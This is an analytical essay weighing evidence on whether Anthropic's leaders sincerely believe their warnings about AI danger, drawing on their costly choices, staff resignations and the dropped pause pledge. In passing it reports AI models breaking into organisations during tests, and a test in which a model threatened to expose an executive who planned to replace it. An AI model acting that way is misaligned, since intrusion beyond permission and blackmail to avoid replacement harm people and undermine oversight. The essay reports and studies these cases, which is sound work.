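| Refusing the Pentagon two uses of Claude | A $200 million contract and other federal work | Approval from staff and civilian customers |
| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | Friction with partners it depends on | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Short-term sales | Goodwill in Washington |
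| Publishing long reports on risk | Staff time and some embarrassment | A reputation for candour |
| Giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | About $75 billion, if this means 5 percent of the company | Good publicity around its flotation |

Other labs have similar commercial incentives, so their choices are a useful comparison. Amodei wrote that competitors use their more permissive biology models as a selling point against Claude, and that as far as he knew no other frontier company refused Chinese-controlled customers. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls. Commercial reasons alone evidently don't force a lab to restrict its biology models, refuse those customers or support export controls. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic makes a lot of its money from programmers, so it probably has less to lose by annoying biologists than a rival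 that hopes to sell to drug companies.

The support for state laws looks more convincing alongside a June 2025 *New York Times* op-ed that Amodei left off the list, in which he opposed a Republican plan to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* quotes him as calling the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and asking for a national transparency standard. The ban would have spared Anthropic every new state rule, and a strategic firm could have kept quiet and let others oppose it.

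Calling for the government to have the power to block models is weaker evidence of sincerity. An essay places little burden on a company unless lawmakers act on it, and the bill that Anthropic later showed to Congress would have made the power hard to use.

Some of the choices show a willingness to lose money but not a fear of AI. A company that thought its models were harmless could still give shares to charity or refuse to help with mass surveillance. The refusal makes it more believable that Amodei's principles sometimes outweigh his interests, but it is not evidence of whether he expects an engineered plague.

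Anthropic's disclosures are more relevant to whether its warnings are sincere. Its staff reviewed 141,000 test runs before announcing in July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, but Google told the public only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic was more forthcoming, but OpenAI had disclosed its own break-in nine days before Anthropic did, which made it riskier for Anthropic to stay silent.

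Mowshowitz accepts that the nine choices required substantial sacrifices, and he doesn't think any was a nefarious scheme. But he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to choose as it did. Those choices are poor evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings, because a firm that was only being strategic would have had to make the same ones.

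The warnings may hurt the companies that issue them. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei's warnings had helped turn Americans against AI, and particularly against the data centres that companies like Anthropic need. Amodei replied that he had discussed benefits and risks about equally, and that the deeper problem was public distrust of companies and governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) adds that Sacks was unconvinced, because he thinks rich industries often get governments to write the rules they want. If Baker was right about the backlash, a company that used fear only to make money had a good reason to stop. But that autumn Amodei published two more essays calling for a slower pace, one before the flotation and one after it.

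### Outsiders who share some of the fears

People with no AI to sell share some of Anthropic's fears, though how far they agree depends on the danger.

Outsiders agree with the labs' warnings most about hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, which sells no models, confirmed that Mythos Preview was a large advance in hacking ability. Trump's Commerce Department ordered limits on Fable 5 over a flaw that Anthropic thought was minor.

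There is less agreement about biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats them as a serious possibility, while the randomized trial with novices gives sceptics some support.

Even eminent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree widely about loss of control. Volker Türk, the United Nations' human rights chief, asked governments in September for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, a request that doesn't depend on believing AI could cause human extinction.

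Some critics take AI's harms seriously but disagree with Anthropic about which matter most. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the company has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm chatbots already do. Criminals have used Claude for fraud and, according to cybersecurity researchers, to steal data from the Mexican government.

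Outside agreement makes it plausible that a well-informed executive would hold these fears, especially about hacking. It can't show that a particular executive does, since he could be pretending. The people who work with him are better placed to judge whether he is sincere.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. He denied that this was a marketing stunt, writing that many executives and senior researchers speak moderately to the press but express fear in private. He said that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but felt they had to develop the technology first because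 nobody else would act responsibly.

If Coxon is right about the private conversations, the labs' leaders understate their fears in public, which is close to the opposite of the charge. His resignation is also evidence that he believes the warnings himself, because people who resign usually lose any shares that have not vested, and Anthropic's shares began trading ten weeks after he left.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed the same evening and estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Stanciuc (2026) opens *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* with that admission, which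 was a strange one for a senior employee to make publicly while the company prepared to sell shares.

Hubinger also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Someone trying to frighten the public into accepting limits on Claude would be unlikely to volunteer that Claude was fairly safe. A critic can accept that Hubinger is sincere and still cite him against restrictions on today's models, at least those justified by the risk of losing control of them.

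Other lab employees have raised concerns like Coxon's and Hubinger's. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees replied to Coxon in agreement. Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI worried that internal models were advancing too fast to release or to develop further safely. El Observador counts twelve people, including Mann and Coxon, who left OpenAI or Anthropic and publicly criticised their approach to safety. Ten of them were at OpenAI when they left, so the concern is not limited to one company's culture.

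But El Observador chose people because they had spoken out, so its list can't show how common such fears are among the thousands who stayed or left quietly. The reasons also varied. Daniel Kokotajlo had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability, and he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement so that he could say so. Caitlin Kalinowski left over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons in OpenAI's Pentagon deal.

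### Was the resignation a publicity campaign?

More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts within about a day, though his account had almost no history. Sacks and others suspected that somebody had organised this. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter article that takes Sacks's side, sets out the evidence. The *Wall Street Journal* published its story at 7:46 p.m., 18 minutes before Coxon announced his resignation. Nathan Calvin, Kokotajlo and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who all campaign on AI safety, were among the first people to share his thread, all within 15 minutes.

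The article also reports that a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first investment round, recommended $516,000 in 2025 for Encode AI, where Calvin works, and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. The article concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post.

The timing is good evidence that Coxon or someone close to him told the newspaper in advance. This is a normal way to get an announcement noticed, and people can want attention for beliefs they sincerely hold. The campaigners' quick responses suggest that he may have told some of them too, or that they follow the same news closely. Their shared funding is a reason not to count them as independent voices, but it does not make Coxon insincere.

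The suspicion that Anthropic staged the resignation is harder to sustain, because Coxon, Amodei and Calvin did not behave like participants in a campaign that the company controlled. Coxon called the company irresponsible while it was preparing to list its shares. Amodei then seems to have tried to limit the damage. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been criticising Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Calvin helped to spread Coxon's warning, but six weeks later he was attacking Anthropic himself.

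Coxon's warning is better evidence of his sincerity than of the danger. He produced no internal documents, and when Wired asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." He was mostly predicting what competition would lead the labs to do.

### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge had been one of the best reasons for outsiders to think the company meant what it said, because it could have stopped Anthropic from earning money when its models were most valuable.

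Other news that month had already raised doubts about the company's priorities. On 9 February Mrinank Sharma, who led a team that researched safeguards, resigned, warning that "the world is in peril". He said that he and his colleagues constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, though he gave no examples. A week before the new policy took effect, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei had admitted the company struggled to balance safety with profits.

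Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He argues that if only Anthropic stopped, less careful labs would carry on, and Anthropic would lose its lead and its influence over them. A sincere firm might well reach this conclusion, but Anthropic could have reached it in 2023, when its rivals were just as unlikely to stop and making the promise required almost no sacrifice. It withdrew the promise when models that might require a pause were much closer.

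Suppose a sincere firm would have dropped the pledge with probability 0.4 and a strategic one with probability 0.8. An observer whose belief in Anthropic's sincerity had reached two thirds after the first costly act would then go back down to one half. The figures are illustrative, but someone who counts costly acts as evidence has to count retreats the same way.

Khlaaf read the change as Anthropic abandoning a "veneer of safety" that no longer helped its business and announcing that it was "open for business". If she is right, safety talk had stopped being good advertising by early 2026, and the even louder warnings of that spring and autumn are hard to explain as marketing.

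Anthropic could still hold back after dropping the pledge. In November Amodei delayed the training of its next model, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that he also paused the general release of new advanced models. These measures are real sacrifices, but Anthropic can end them whenever it likes, and outsiders cannot predict whether it would hold back if a competitor were about to overtake it.

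### The rest of Calvin's list

Four of Calvin's items concern the race: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research, and Anthropic's statement that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of its AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call to slow down.

That may clear him of breaking a promise he had just made in September, but it doesn't answer the more serious complaint, because he had been warning about powerful AI for years. One of his reasons for wanting to slow down was AI that helps to build its successors, which is also what Hubinger fears most, and Anthropic was paying to develop it. A strategic firm would spend the money to win customers, but a sincere one might also spend it, believing it had to lead, so the spending is a poor guide to sincerity. It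 does show that if Anthropic's leaders are sincerely afraid, their fear has not made them stop.

Calvin also objected that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate "frontier compliance framework", which was weaker than its main policy and had no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei cited the need for flexibility, as he had when defending the dropped pledge. That defence is less reassuring because flexibility has not led to stricter rules for the company itself.

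Mowshowitz conceded that Anthropic could have handled the other three items better. One was the comment "you can't do safety from second place", made after the White House accord on AI in September. Another was the draft bill, which he thought showed that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce rules at all.

The third was a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins by Claude were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this. The letter damages its reputation for candour, but it also fits poorly with the charge that the company inflates dangers to win regulation. Companies tend to play down their own accidents, and Anthropic apparently did so even though alarming lawmakers would have helped its case for new laws.

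### Motivated reasoning and the need to lead

A company can arrive at convenient beliefs without lying. In motivated reasoning, people look hard for flaws in a conclusion they dislike and accept one they like on weaker evidence, and they sincerely believe the result.

Observers should be most suspicious of Anthropic's belief that, because AI is dangerous, the company should be among the first to build it. That belief has helped to justify a business worth more than a trillion dollars, whereas the belief that AI is dangerous has, on its own, mixed effects on a company that sells it.

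Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic hopes to raise standards across the industry by showing that a lab can develop AI responsibly. He believes this works far better if the company is at the frontier. A lab with outdated models can't study the newest dangers, and competitors have little reason to copy a company that is losing. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique, grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach is less sure that Anthropic influenced its competitors, because shared pressure from regulators could also explain why the labs adopted similar safety policies.

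Whether Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier reduces danger depends on how much it speeds up other labs. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 15 percent if Anthropic didn't exist. If it stays at the frontier, it has a one in four chance of building superintelligence first, and its greater care would then cut the risk to 10 percent. That lowers the overall risk to 13.75 percent. But if the added competition makes every lab hurry, and this raises the risk by 2 percentage points whoever wins, the overall risk is 15.75 percent and Anthropic has made things worse. The strategy reduces danger only if the added competition raises the risk by less than 1.25 points. Nobody can measure the true increase, and Anthropic's leaders have a large financial stake in its being small.

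A lead is also useful only if the company eventually uses it for safety. In CA23's view, Anthropic intends to build the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 predicts that the lead will be less than a month, which is very little time for a problem that Hubinger says the company has no plan to solve.

Nate Soares, who posts as So8res and wrote a book with Yudkowsky on the danger of superintelligence, doesn't claim to know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology more carefully than a competitor would. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By this standard, he thinks Anthropic does not behave sensibly even if its leaders' view of the world is correct. Though he criticizes the company, he takes its leaders' stated beliefs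 seriously enough to judge them by those beliefs.

In his November essay Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Motivated reasoning makes this promise hard to rely on, since the people who would have to change their minds would lose the most by doing so. A rule written in advance offers some protection, because the company chooses the conditions for stopping before it knows how much money it will lose. This is another reason the dropped pledge matters, since even a perfectly honest company would have needed it.

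### What sincerity would and would not establish

The most serious form of the charge is that Anthropic's leaders invent dangers in order to profit, which is false if they believe their warnings. The early writings, the costly choices and the staff's testimony make it more likely than not that they believe the danger is serious. This evidence supports the sincerity of their general fear better than the sincerity of any particular announcement, because a person can sincerely expect a catastrophe and still exaggerate what a model did in a test.

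Sincere people may be tempted to exaggerate the danger in a good cause. In one Anthropic exercise, testers gave a model access to a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose him. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". The team member was probably worried about misaligned AI, but lawmakers can't learn from a scene designed to alarm them how often a model would behave that way in an ordinary office.

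Sincerity also doesn't give anyone the right to decide for the public. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which reposts an Axios report, many people inside Anthropic believe that humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. One of the company's old product slides described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei rejects the idea of handing over government and says that Axios confused it with automating particular tasks. If some of his colleagues do believe it, their sincerity won't reassure people who want to keep governing themselves.

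A greedy company would probably open a restricted model to everyone once that became more profitable, but a sincerely frightened one might keep it closed even after outside tests found little danger, because it would still suspect that the tests had missed something.
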